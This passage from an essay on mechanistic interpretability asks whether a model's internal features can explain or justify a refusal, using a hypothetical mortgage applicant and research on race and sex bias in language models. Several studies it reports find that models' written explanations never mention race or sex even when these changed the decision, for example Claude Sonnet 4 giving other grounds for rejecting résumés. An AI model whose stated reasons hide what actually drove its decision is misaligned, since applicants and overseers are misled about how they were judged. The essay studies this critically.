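Tripathy and Buckmann also looked at what the names did inside the model. At each layer, they subtracted the activations for each White-named application from those for its Black-named twin and averaged the results:

μ = average of (h_Black − h_White)

The length of μ grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The researchers compared μ with the activations at two layers, one of them near the peak, and at both it was only about 1 per cent as long.

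To see whether this difference could affect decisions, they took 32 White-named applicants whom the model had approved and steered the activations towards the Black-named average:

new activations = h + α·μ

Steering layers 18 to 24 with α at 40 turned nearly all 32 approvals into refusals. But steering rarely turned refusals into approvals, whichever group the applicants belonged to.

Steering in the late layers did little, although μ is longest there. The researchers therefore took the μ from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, where it reversed all 32 approvals with an α of only 10. They conclude that the late difference is more than noise and that the model has learned not to use it. The first conclusion is well supported. But the lower α doesn't show that the late signal is more potent, since a longer vector changes the activations more at the same α.

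For Dana, the important number is α. Changing a name from one group to the other moves the activations by one μ on average. The weakest steering the researchers tried was five times that, and the steering that reversed nearly every approval was forty times. If μ is 1 per cent of the size of the activations, forty times μ is 40 per cent. The experiment shows that a race-related difference could sway the model if something made it much stronger. That is a concern for anyone securing the system, but it doesn't show that the difference swayed the model at its ordinary strength. The name swap tests that, and it changed 22 of 1,500 decisions, with no clear direction.

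Any push of this size might cause refusals, especially in a model that already refuses nearly three-quarters of applicants. To test this, Tripathy and Buckmann recomputed μ from placebo pairs, in which both names were White-associated or both were Black-associated. Steering with these vectors reversed far fewer approvals, so a difference between two names is not enough to produce the original effect. But the placebo vectors were also much shorter, so the same α gave a weaker push. Scaling them to the original vector's length would make the comparison fairer.

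The pattern also varies between models, so a lender can't reassure Dana by citing a test of a different model. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on approved applicants with Black-associated names, the reverse of the result in Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering made the output incoherent before it reliably changed any decisions.

The researchers also looked for race among Gemma's features, using sparse autoencoders at four layers. They ranked the features by how much their activation differed between the two sets of names, after controlling for credit score, income and the other facts. None of the top features was recognisably related to race. Either the information is spread over many features, or autoencoders with about 16,000 features are too small to have a separate feature for race.

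The same may happen outside lending. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that internal signals that could change hiring rates differed between demographic groups, even where the decisions did not directly show a difference.

### A race feature in clinical notes

Race features do appear elsewhere. Ahsan and Wallace searched for them in two Gemma 2 models, using hospital discharge summaries of patients who had reported being Black or White. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned race. They trained a classifier to predict the patient's race from the model's features, then examined the feature with the most weight. In the larger model, this feature was stronger for a randomly chosen Black patient than for a randomly chosen White one about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

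In both models, the feature was active on the words "Black" and "African-American". In the smaller model, it was also active on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. More troublingly, it responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds, imprisonment and fights with the police.

A feature like this would be hard to interpret in Dana's file. If it were active, it might be responding to her name or to a line in her letter about a brother in prison. Even the second case wouldn't show that race played no part, because the model has stored race and prison together.

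To test whether the race feature affected answers, Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to read notes on 500 patients, state each patient's race, and judge whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. When they strengthened the feature, the share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. This comparison is rough because the White features came from later layers. In the middle layers, where the researchers had found the race features, the only candidates responded to any use of the word "white", as in "white blood cell".

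These numbers are alarming, but they don't measure how much a patient's race normally matters. The researchers picked the steering strength on a separate set of notes, using a score that rose with the share of "Yes" answers and fell as the text became less fluent. Picking the strength this way tends to produce a large effect.

None of the explanations from either model mentioned race as a factor. After steering, for example, one model described a patient as African American, as the prompt required, and then attributed its "Yes" to stress, anxiety and medication.

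More realistic tasks gave weaker results. The researchers made two versions of each case, one describing the patient as Black and one as White, and asked whether the notes pointed to a particular condition or whether the patient should get pain relief. Even without steering, changing the patient's race shifted the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits by 0.15 to 0.51 on average, depending on the model and task. All five shifts were statistically significant, but they did not always disadvantage Black patients; the smaller model's scores favoured pain relief more for Black patients than for White patients.

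Ahsan and Wallace then switched off every feature they could connect with race, seven in one model and nine in the other. Marks and colleagues had repaired their biography classifier in much the same way, but here the method barely worked. The logit differences changed by about 3 per cent at most. The gap between Black and White patients stayed the same in three of the five cases and shrank in the other two, by 0.05 from 0.51 and by 0.03 from 0.18. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race did better in four cases but overcorrected in the fifth.

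Most of the influence must therefore have come through something else. The researchers suggest that in complicated tasks, the model's representation of race may be spread out and entangled with clinical concepts. If so, removing it would also remove medical information, and someone would have to judge whether an active clinical feature was a proxy for race.

### Sex is easier to locate

An internal test may be more reliable for sex than for race. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter model to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, and 94 per cent were women. They then took the activations from one middle layer for the word "Male" in a short sentence and copied them into the prompt about multiple sclerosis. When they at least doubled the strength of the copied activations, every invented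 patient was a man.

Race was harder to change. It affected the output from early layers as well as middle ones, and changing a single layer had a weaker effect. Changing several neighbouring layers together worked better but still didn't produce a complete switch. Hu and colleagues also found race cues spread across many neurons, some of which responded to countries, languages or surnames. Reversing and magnifying the signals of selected neurons changed some biased predictions but left much of the effect in place.

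A model can clearly represent a person's sex even when the text doesn't state it. Ahsan and colleagues got the same result when they copied activations from the words "prostate cancer" instead of "Male". In sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers, these activations changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 cases. A mortgage file might contain similar clues. If Dana's letter says that she started her job seven months ago after maternity leave, the model could pick up her sex from the same sentence that describes her employment.

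Separating the two would then take a more careful comparison than swapping "Dana" for "Daniel". The lender could keep the length of the career break the same but change the reason from maternity leave to something else, such as caring for a parent. That still wouldn't isolate sex perfectly, because people draw different conclusions from different kinds of leave, and a model's output may also depend on the kind of leave.

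### Hiring decisions that change with the context

A model that passes a name test in a short prompt may fail it in ordinary use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in the signals of race and sex. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In a simple set-up, interview rates were nearly equal. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. In one model, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11.

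All these gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the effects were smaller for sex. The researchers deleted the company's remarks about diversity to see whether they were responsible, but this made little difference. Together with the loan results from Arcuschin and colleagues, these findings are a reason not to assume the direction of an effect. For example, Dana might ask whether her race had counted against her and learn that it had counted slightly in her favour.

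The finding also limits what she can learn from the mortgage study. Tripathy and Buckmann's prompt was only a few lines long, and Vohra and Ravikiran also used short prompts. Neither study shows what would happen with a prompt that contained a lender's full credit policy and a letter from the applicant. The lender should test her file with its exact prompt.

Karvonen and Marks also added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Some models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), which examined loan approvals and interest rates, similarly found signs that a model treated the university someone attended as an indicator of race. Removing Dana's name from her application would not necessarily hide her race from the model.

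To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations. For each layer, they found a direction u along which activations differed between Black and White people in a separate set of synthetic examples, and did the same for men and women. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

new activations = v − (v·u − b)·u

Here v is the original list of activations, v·u measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint. If the two groups average 3 and 5, b is 4. If Dana's activations lie at 5.4, the edit would subtract 1.4 along that direction and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. The researchers applied the edit at every layer and every token.

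In the four open models the researchers could edit, the remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gaps between colleges. Because the researchers had derived the direction without using colleges, this is the best evidence that race, rather than the colleges' prestige, caused those gaps.

This is closer to the test Dana needs than steering at forty times the usual strength, because it removes a signal that was already there. If her gap fell from +1.2 to +1.0 after the edit, that would be some evidence that her race had raised it. But an edit can have other effects. In the realistic setting, Gemma 3 12B accepted 53.5 per cent of candidates before the edit and 67.0 per cent after it. If the edit had only raised the rate for White candidates to the rate for Black candidates, closing that 12-point gap would have added only 6 points to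 the overall rate, so the model must also have become more lenient for some other reason. If an edited model approved Dana, the lender would have to check whether it had also started approving White applicants with files like hers.

The written reasoning was again uninformative. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signals of race and sex changed, but never mentioned either. It offered one candidate an interview, citing 20 years' experience and an engineering degree. It rejected the same résumé under another name, partly for its dated format and lack of experience at modern technology companies. Someone who received only the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that the name had affected the decision.

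### What "no race feature was active" would be worth to Dana

Suppose the lender tells Dana that no race feature was active when the model refused her. This is weak evidence even for the claim that the model did not represent her race. Using autoencoders, Tripathy and Buckmann found no race feature in a model whose activations differed measurably with the name. A feature labelled as a university or a district could also carry information about her race.

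It is even weaker evidence that race did not influence the score. In Ahsan and Wallace's realistic tasks, changing a patient's stated race changed the scores, but switching off the race features removed at most a sixth of that effect, and usually none of it. A lender that relied on those features would have missed most of race's influence.

The statement would be stronger evidence if the lender could show that its method works. It could report how often a race feature was active in other applications where a name swap is known to move the gap. If the rate was nine in ten, finding no active race feature in Dana's case would be some evidence that her name did not move the gap, but if it was one in ten, the finding would be very little evidence. An active race feature would be more informative, because the lender could switch it off and test its effect.

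Dana would learn more from a test that needs no features. The lender could run her file through its usual prompt under many names, then change the address and any other details that hint at race, and give her the gaps as well as the letters. With results like those in the invented table, it could truthfully tell her that none of the names it tried would have got her the loan. But it couldn't yet say that her race had played no part, because a difference of 0.2 might be chance or a small, real effect. Even an effect too small to change the letter could matter to whether the refusal was justified.

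## Do readable features amount to the reasons for a decision?

Suppose the lender has tested its feature labels on loan applications, switched features off while the model processed Dana's file, and written to her: "The model refused your application because your loan was high relative to the property's value." If a human underwriter wrote this about her own decision, she would be giving her motivating reason, the consideration in light of which she decided. But "because" can also introduce a cause that nobody weighed, as when a bridge collapses because its bolts have rusted. Dana can't tell from the letter whether it gives a motivating reason or only a cause.

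The strongest argument that she has been told a reason goes like this:

1. The features have the content that their labels state.
2. They moved the model to refuse.
3. A consideration that has content, bears on the question and moves a decider is that decider's motivating reason.
4. So the labelled features state the reasons for the refusal.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from how we explain human decisions. An underwriter might know six things that count against lending to Dana and refuse her because of only one. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that explaining an action by its reasons is a kind of causal explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought that only causation could distinguish the reason someone acted on from the other reasons she had. We mostly have to take the underwriter's word for which reason she acted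 on, but researchers can switch off a model's candidate reasons one at a time, so they might even know the model's reasons better than the underwriter's.

### What a feature is about

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word "feature" for both the *vehicle*, a direction in the activations that takes part in the computation, and the *content*, what that direction represents, such as a loan's size relative to the home's value. Switching a feature off is an experiment on the vehicle, whereas the label on Dana's list is a claim about the content. The first step of the argument assumes that this claim is true.

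Cappelen and Dever agree that the argument needs content. "Without content, there are no reasons," they write. But they think content depends on facts outside the system, as it does for people, so no one can find it in the system's internal computations. A name refers to a particular person because a chain of earlier uses leads back to her, and a scan of the speaker's brain would not reveal that chain. Lucie's score of 550 is about credit risk partly because programmers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given to past applicants. With different training data, the same network might have estimated people's politics.

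They also note that people have always explained and justified their decisions without knowing how their brains compute. This shows that such knowledge is unnecessary, not that it is irrelevant, though they find the second conclusion very tempting. People manage without brain scans because they can question one another and compare the answers with what each person does. Models can answer questions too, but when Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, only evidence from inside the model revealed that it had added them differently.

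Their point about outside facts is sound, but it weakens feature labels less than it seems to. Researchers label a feature from the texts that activate it, and those texts are about things outside the model, such as loans and houses. They can also test the feature's effects by ablation. If a feature's content depends on its causes and uses, researchers can investigate both.

Some accounts of content start from the way smoke carries information about fire, or a thermometer about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this tradition with researchers' use of probes. It argues that if representing something means carrying information about it, there is no special barrier to a language model representing the world.

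Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose half of all applicants ask for a large loan relative to the home's value, so the uncertainty about whether an applicant did so is 1 bit. The feature is active for 90 per cent of these applicants and for 10 per cent of the others. After checking the feature, an analyst would still have about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the feature carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether the loan is large relative to the home's value. If the feature were active for half of each group, it would carry no information about this.

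Carrying information is too weak a test of representation, because almost everything carries information about almost everything connected with it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, but we don't say that it represents the ink.

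Yetman therefore proposes four conditions that together are enough for representation. An internal state must carry information about something, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable the system to behave in robust ways that relate to the thing represented. Finally, the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. For example, a person exploits the map's information about the city by using it to find a street, but not by using it to soak up spilled milk.

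The behaviour doesn't have to be successful. A traveller who always holds the map upside down will get lost in a consistent way, but she is still using it. Similarly, the loan feature could represent the size of Dana's loan even if the model drew poor conclusions from it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out a related list by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Researchers should be able to copy the relevant activity from one input into another so that the model wrongly treats the second as the first. The lender could try this with Omar, who asked to borrow only 60 per cent of his home's value, by setting his loan feature to Dana's activation of 3.5. His gap would rise from −0.2 to +1.2, and the model would refuse him.

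That result would show only that the feature pushes the model towards refusal, as a feature for "bad application" would also do. So the lender should also ask the model about the size of Omar's deposit. If the model now calls it small, and suggests borrowing less when asked how he could improve his application, the label fits much better, because a feature about the size of a loan would explain both answers and a general push towards refusal would not.

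The same tests help with a worry that Cappelen and Dever raise with the example of a stop-sign detector. The detector is trained on photographs and learns to respond to a complicated pattern that the stop signs in them share. Small changes that a person would hardly notice can separate the pattern from the signs, and then the detector fails. Cappelen and Dever use the example against the proposal to drop talk of content and treat a system's outputs just as evidence, but it applies equally well to labels. The loan feature might respond to any large number followed by "per cent". The lender can check by writing "nine-tenths of the value" instead, or by adding an irrelevant sentence about a 90 per cent attendance record.

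Features may also lack the form of a reason. A reason is something that could be true or false, such as that Dana's loan is high relative to the home's value. Williams and colleagues note that a feature might represent only a property or a concept, and that researchers know little about how models build whole propositions out of such parts. The loan feature, for example, might be active whenever a text discusses large loans. The lender could test this by adding "This loan is not high relative to the property's value" to Omar's file. If the feature became strongly active, it would represent a topic, and its presence in Dana's case would not show that the model had represented a fact about her.

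These tests are ordinary, and a feature could pass them all, so the first step of the argument can be true of particular features. Yetman takes no position, though, on whether language models represent the world or only features of text, or on whether their representations amount to beliefs.

### Causes that are not reasons

The second step requires that switching off the feature lowers the gap in Dana's own file. If it does, and also reverses the refusal, as in the earlier table, then the loan feature has the right content and caused the refusal. Whether that makes it a reason depends on the third step, which is the weakest.

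Davidson himself raised the classic difficulty. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His want and belief have the right content, bear directly on what to do, and bring about the result he wanted. Yet they are not his reasons for letting go, because he never chooses to let go and does not act for any reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

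A model could have its own version. Suppose that in the training texts, multiple-choice questions about large mortgages happened to have B as the right answer more often than A. The loan feature might then raise the score for the letter B whatever B stands for. It would be about the size of Dana's loan, and it would cause her refusal, but her loan would have counted against her no more than the climber's wish counted as a decision. (The model that approved everyone, possibly because A is a common letter, shows that this sort of thing is not far-fetched.)

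The lender can test for this by swapping the letters, so that A means deny and B means approve. Call the part of the feature's effect that favours refusal *m*, and the part that favours the letter B *l*. If the feature adds 1.4 to the gap with the original letters and 1.0 after the swap, then

m + l = 1.4 and m − l = 1.0, so m = 1.2 and l = 0.2

Most of the effect follows the meaning of the answer. If the feature instead subtracted 1.4 from the gap after the swap, the whole effect would follow the letter, and the lender's sentence to Dana would be badly misleading. The calculation assumes that the two parts add up and that the swap doesn't change how active the feature is, which the lender can check.

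Ruling out one deviant route doesn't rule out the others. *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* states the general problem that a causal theory needs conditions strict enough to exclude every deviant case, but not so strict that they also exclude ordinary intentional acts. Some philosophers conclude that the missing ingredient is not causal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, motivating reasons are those that the agent *takes* to favour and justify her action, and that guide her in acting. The climber's wish caused his grip to loosen, but he was not acting on it as a justification for letting go at that moment.

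There is much dispute over whether a language model can take one thing to count in favour of another. Williams and colleagues distinguish a proposition from a system's attitude towards it. Believing that a house is on fire differs from intending to set it on fire, although both concern the same state of affairs. At best, a feature label gives the proposition. If "high loan" is active, the model might be registering that the loan is high, considering the possibility, or representing what some other lender would think.

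The best reply is that taking something as a reason means giving it a certain role, and that a model can do this without any inner experience of weighing things up. To treat a loan's size as a reason against lending, a system would have to respond to it in several connected ways. A larger loan would make refusal more likely, whichever letter or word stood for refusal. The system would give the size less weight when another fact made it matter less. It would also use the size sensibly in related questions, such as how large a deposit to require, and ignore it in unrelated ones, such as whether the applicant's letter has spelling mistakes.

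Language models have at least some of this flexibility. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", and it answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 normally pushed the model to say "9". Here, signs that the sum was only one step in a longer problem also led later features to use the 9 as an intermediate result. The effect of the same information therefore depended on the task. This is much simpler than weighing an applicant's circumstances, but it is more than a fixed push towards one answer.

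A feature can also play this role to a greater or lesser extent. Williams and colleagues describe work by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who propose four requirements for calling a model's representation a belief. The better a representation satisfies them, the more useful it is to think of it as belief-like. Motivating reasons could work the same way. A feature that passed only the letter test would count weakly as a motivating reason, and a feature that responded appropriately to a wide range of other facts would count much more strongly.

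Critics can fairly object that this standard for having a reason is too easy to meet. A spreadsheet that refuses every loan above 85 per cent of a home's value contains a cell about the size of the loan, and the number in that cell causes the refusal, yet nobody would say the spreadsheet had a reason. But the spreadsheet also fails most of the tests, because its cell does one thing and would do it whatever else were true of the applicant. Someone who thinks reasons require consciousness, or a capacity to care about the outcome, will not be persuaded even by a system that passes every test. No experiment on features could settle that disagreement, but Dana does not need to settle it to want to know how the model used the facts about her.

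### A large loan, a loan number and chest pain

"Loan high relative to property value" is the most favourable case for the argument because the consideration plainly bears on whether to lend. If Dana stopped paying and the house sold for only $240,000, the lender would lose $30,000 of her $270,000 loan, ignoring repayments and costs. At the same sale price, it would lose nothing on Omar's $180,000 loan. An underwriter who cited the size of Dana's loan would be giving an ordinary reason.

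To test whether the model uses the loan's size as a reason, the lender could change Dana's application to include a guarantor who has promised to cover the first $50,000 of any loss. The loan's size would then pose much less risk to the lender, although Dana would still have to make the larger monthly payments. If the feature's contribution fell from +1.4 to about +0.5, the model would be treating the loan's size roughly as a careful underwriter would. If it stayed at +1.4, the model would seem to be responding to the loan's size regardless of the risk to the lender.

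A consideration can still be a reason when it is applied out of fixed habit. Some underwriters never lend above 85 per cent, without asking about guarantors, and the size of the loan is still their reason. The guarantor test is therefore most useful for finding out what the consideration was. The lender should not tell Dana that the model based its decision on possible losses on the house if removing most of those losses made no difference.

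A loan number is a much worse candidate for a reason. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten open language models the details of real loan applicants from Ghana, Germany and the United States and asked whether each was likely to repay. The American records included a loan number, such as "LP002101". Using a few of the medium-sized models, the researchers replaced parts of the input with other values from the test data and measured the effect on the output. They found that the loan number influenced most decisions for the American data. It had a large influence for both applicants whose results they show, one with an income of 63,337 and the other with an income of 2,900.

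These experiments tested words in the input rather than features inside the model, and the researchers call them inconclusive. The models were also poor at the task. None did better than a simple logistic regression when given the applicants' details in the default format and no worked examples. Newer models may well ignore the number. Still, the finding is a problem for the argument for readable features.

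A lender might look inside such a model and find a feature labelled "loan number". The label would be readable and might be accurate, and switching the feature off might reverse the refusal. The applicant would then have a clear explanatory reason for the refusal and good grounds to complain. But it would be strange to say that the model had refused her *in the light of* her loan number, because nothing suggests that it treated the number as relevant to whether she would repay.

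People can have terrible motivating reasons, so the trouble with a loan number is not simply that it is a bad reason. An underwriter might refuse an applicant because she believes that numbers ending in 13 bring bad luck. Her belief connects the number with the decision. If she learned that the number had been misread, she would change her mind, and she would also worry about other things ending in 13. Someone would have to find a similar connection in the model to show that it was like her.

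The loan number might be relevant to the decision. If the bank numbers its applications in order, a high number could indicate a recent application, made when interest rates were different. The American dataset is also public, so a model might have seen some of these numbers next to their outcomes during training and could use them to recall an answer instead of working one out. Both explanations are speculation, but the lender could test them by giving the same applicants new numbers, first in the original order and then at random. The test might show that the label "loan number" was accurate but incomplete, because the model was using the number as a sign of the application date.

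The chest-pain example raises a different problem. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a 45-year-old man who had become tired and slightly breathless over the past month, and whose ankles were swollen by evening. They asked for the one question a doctor should put to him, and the model suggested asking about chest pain.

In the attribution graph, features for swollen ankles and breathlessness fed into features for heart failure. The graph also contained features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart), but the man's listed symptoms contributed only weakly to them, and it was unclear what had activated them. Both sets of features, along with more general ones for heart symptoms, raised the score for "chest".

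A doctor would have a good reason to ask this question, because the answer would help to distinguish acute coronary syndrome, which typically causes sudden, severe chest pain, from heart failure, which usually does not. After its answer, the model added an explanation claiming that chest pain would change the approach to the diagnosis. But the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing how likely the pain was under each diagnosis. Nor could they tell whether it was influenced by the fact that acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening.

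So even if every label here is right and every feature contributed, the list of features still leaves out the reason. The reason might be "chest pain would distinguish two possible diagnoses" or only "this sounds like a heart problem, and heart problems go with chest pain". Both draw on the same concepts, so the list would look much the same for either.

An experiment could separate them if it offered the model a choice of symptoms for which the two ways of reasoning give different answers. The strengths of association in this example are invented:

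| Symptom | Link with first diagnosis | Link with second diagnosis | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Symptom Y | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

A model that adds up associations would generate a question about X, which goes with both diagnoses and so can't help to choose between them, while a model that compares the diagnoses would generate one about Y. If a model reliably generated questions about Y in many such cases, researchers would have good evidence that it was comparing the diagnoses, even before they found the mechanism.

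Dana's refusal has a similar problem. Her list shows "short time in job" at +0.7 and "steady income" at −0.9, and the lender might write that the model "weighed" one against the other. In her invented graph, "steady income" lowers the gap directly, but it also weakens "income may stop", the conclusion that the model drew from her short time in the job. Her income therefore both outweighs a point against her and gives a reason to doubt that point. An underwriter would regard these as different thoughts, and Dana might answer them differently. Showing this difference is an advantage of a graph over a list, provided that the links are accurate.

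### The model's reasons or the lender's

The phrase "a decider" in the argument also implies that there is only one. The model computes two scores, but it can't lend money or refuse anyone a mortgage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language model, which returns probabilities for the next token, from the larger system that uses them. They write that models may think, but "only systems behave". Most mechanistic interpretability describes the model alone.

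In Dana's case, the features account for the gap of +1.2, but the lender set the cut-off at zero. If the lender had approved everyone below +1.5, the same features at the same strengths would have led to a loan. The features can't explain why the lender chose zero, because the model had no part in that choice.

If someone asked the lender's staff why they had refused Dana, they might truthfully answer that they had followed the software. They might have trusted it because it was cheap and had done well on past loans. On this view, the size of Dana's loan was at most the model's reason, and the lender's reason was the letter B.

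Cappelen and Dever suggest that AI systems might become part of their users' minds. If so, the model's reasons could be the lender's too. The suggestion draws on the idea of the extended mind, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Their example is a man called Otto, who relies on a notebook so thoroughly that it arguably forms part of his memory. They note that he consults the notebook constantly, has easy access to it, automatically accepts what he reads there, and consciously accepted the information at some point in the past.

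The lender meets the first three conditions: it consults the model on every application, gets an immediate answer and acts on it. But it doesn't meet the fourth, because it has never consciously accepted that a formal letter should count against an applicant. Nobody there knew that formal letters did count against applicants until somebody examined the features. Cappelen and Dever treat the four conditions as open to revision, and the case for extending a company's "mind" is weaker than the case for extending Otto's. The fourth condition still matters here, because a lender can hardly claim a consideration as its own reason if it would be astonished to learn of it.

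The lender can adopt a consideration as its own before the model makes a decision. Suppose the lender writes in the model's prompt that loans above 85 per cent of a home's value require a year in the same job, and tests show that the model uses its loan and job features to apply this policy. The lender then had a reason, and the features are evidence that this reason affected the decision in Dana's case. This is probably the best use of an internal account for stating reasons, because the lender already knows its reasons and only has to check that the model acted on them.

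Adopting a reason afterwards is more dubious. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Reducing childhood obesity would be a good reason for the tax, but the government might have introduced it because many of its new legislators owned shares in bottled-water companies. Similarly, a lender that first learns about the loan feature when Dana complains may find the feature acceptable and decide to keep using the model. From then on, it can say with some justification that it refuses people because of the size of their loans, but it can't truthfully say that this was its reason for refusing Dana.

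### What kind of explanation the research offers

Philosophers who study mechanistic interpretability mostly describe its aim in terms of causes and functions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the search for explanations that concern the model rather than the larger system, refer to things that really exist in it, trace a continuous chain from cause to effect, and could turn out to be false. They contrast these with *telic* explanations, which refer to a purpose, such as that the heart is for pumping blood. An underwriter's reason is closer to the telic kind, because it presents the refusal as a way of avoiding a loss. By this definition, an explanation of Dana's refusal could succeed completely without mentioning a motivating reason.

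The definition doesn't show that such reasons are absent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that a model that has learned to generalise contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour, as computations over representations. They call an account faithful in the explanatory sense only if its steps match the model's internal steps, and not just its outputs. The guarantor and letter tests measure only outputs, so showing *how* the model used the size of the loan also requires evidence from inside the model.

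In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook compare the field to biology. They want researchers to find a system's working parts, establish what each one does, and show how they produce its behaviour together. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Knowing that the label had influenced the result did not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers could explain this once they found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

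This is a better explanation than "the label did it", because it helps to predict other mistakes and gives the label a role in the system. But it would be odd to say that CLIP took the word "phone" as a reason to think the apple was a phone, as a shopper might trust the label on a closed box. The written word activated the same neurons that a picture of a phone would. An explanation can describe content and function in detail and still describe something more like a confusion than a judgement.

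Williams and colleagues add that a model need not have one correct division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and the best level depends on what they want to know. So researchers haven't necessarily made a mistake when they find that one feature splits into several. This also makes it less important to find a single correct statement of the reason for a decision. "You asked for too large a loan" and "your deposit was too small" can describe the same consideration, and an underwriter could use either. But a lender shouldn't divide the loan feature into pieces until none looks important, or merge it with "short time in job" under a label such as "overall risk".

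### How much a readable label adds

A tested label turns a cause that Dana can't interpret, such as "feature 4,812 contributed +1.4", into one that she can dispute, for example by showing that the lender has undervalued the house. This helps her a great deal in practice, but the account still gives only explanatory reasons. In the loan-number example, the label is easy to read, but it doesn't bring the account any closer to identifying a consideration on which the model decided.

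Evidence about how the model uses the feature moves the account towards motivating reasons. If the loan feature follows the meaning of the answer instead of the letter, matters less when a guarantor covers the risk, and affects related questions in sensible ways, it is fair to tell Dana that the model counted the size of her loan against her. Someone who doubts that models have reasons can still accept this as an accurate description of how the model works. Telling her "The model judged that you were likely to default" would require further evidence that the model had represented her chance of defaulting and used it. Telling her "We judged that you were likely to default" would also require that somebody at the lender had made that judgement, or that the lender had adopted it as policy before she applied.

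## Why an accurate account of causes does not justify a refusal

Suppose researchers overcome every difficulty described so far and give Dana a complete and correct account of her refusal. Every label fits, none of the computation is left in error nodes, and no other circuit explains the refusal as well. The account also shows that the model follows a clear rule, which Dana doesn't meet: anyone who wants to borrow more than 85 per cent of a home's value needs at least a year in the same job. She now knows how her application led to the letter B, but she can still ask whether the lender should have refused her.

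### What a justification needs

To justify the refusal, the lender has to show that the facts it relied on are true, its standard is acceptable, it applied the standard correctly to Dana, and it was entitled to make the decision. These requirements overlap with three questions Lazar asks about any use of power: what the powerful do with it, how they do it, and who they are. Lazar thinks a good enough result can sometimes outweigh a lack of proper procedure or authority, but the lack still counts against the decision.

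Dana's account shows only what the model took from her application, so it would be just as complete if a clerk had mistakenly typed "seven months" instead of "seven years". It does give her a short list of entries worth checking for errors.

The account also identifies the standard, which the lender may not have known, but it doesn't show whether the standard is acceptable. Data on past loans could show whether people with less than a year in a job default more often. Even if they do, somebody has to argue that it is fair to refuse them, including those who moved to a better-paid job. Babic and colleagues doubt that a machine can settle such questions by collecting facts. They argue that even facts about what most people think is right wouldn't be enough, because a whole population can agree on a practice as wrong as slavery.

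The account is most useful for checking how the lender applied its standard. It shows whether the rule operated in Dana's case and whether anything else, such as the wording of the text, affected the result. But someone must still judge whether Dana is in "the same job" if she does the same work for a new employer. The account shows how the model treated that change, but not how the lender ought to treat it.

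Nobody can tell from the model's activations whether the lender was entitled to make the decision, because they would be the same if the lender had lost its licence the day before. Lazar imagines a town whose computer secretly picks 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of its choice. If one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter, the order may be sensible, but Lazar argues that the constable still has no authority because nobody can establish that the town chose him.

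Susienka argues in *Philosophy of AI* that a decision-maker needs more than a valid appointment. Someone who faces life in prison, or loses cover for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake. A mortgage refusal is less grave, and people will disagree about whether it also requires a decision from such a person. If it does, no rule inside a model could meet the requirement, however good the rule.

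### One mechanism, two lenders

Northgate is an ordinary bank. It publishes the rule about loans above 85 per cent, applies it to everyone, and has good evidence that the rule keeps borrowers out of debts they can't afford. Firststep is a public fund that parliament created for people with small deposits. The law forbids Firststep to count a small deposit against anyone, and the fund advertises this to applicants. Firststep bought the same model as Northgate and uses the same prompt, but it didn't check what rule the model follows.

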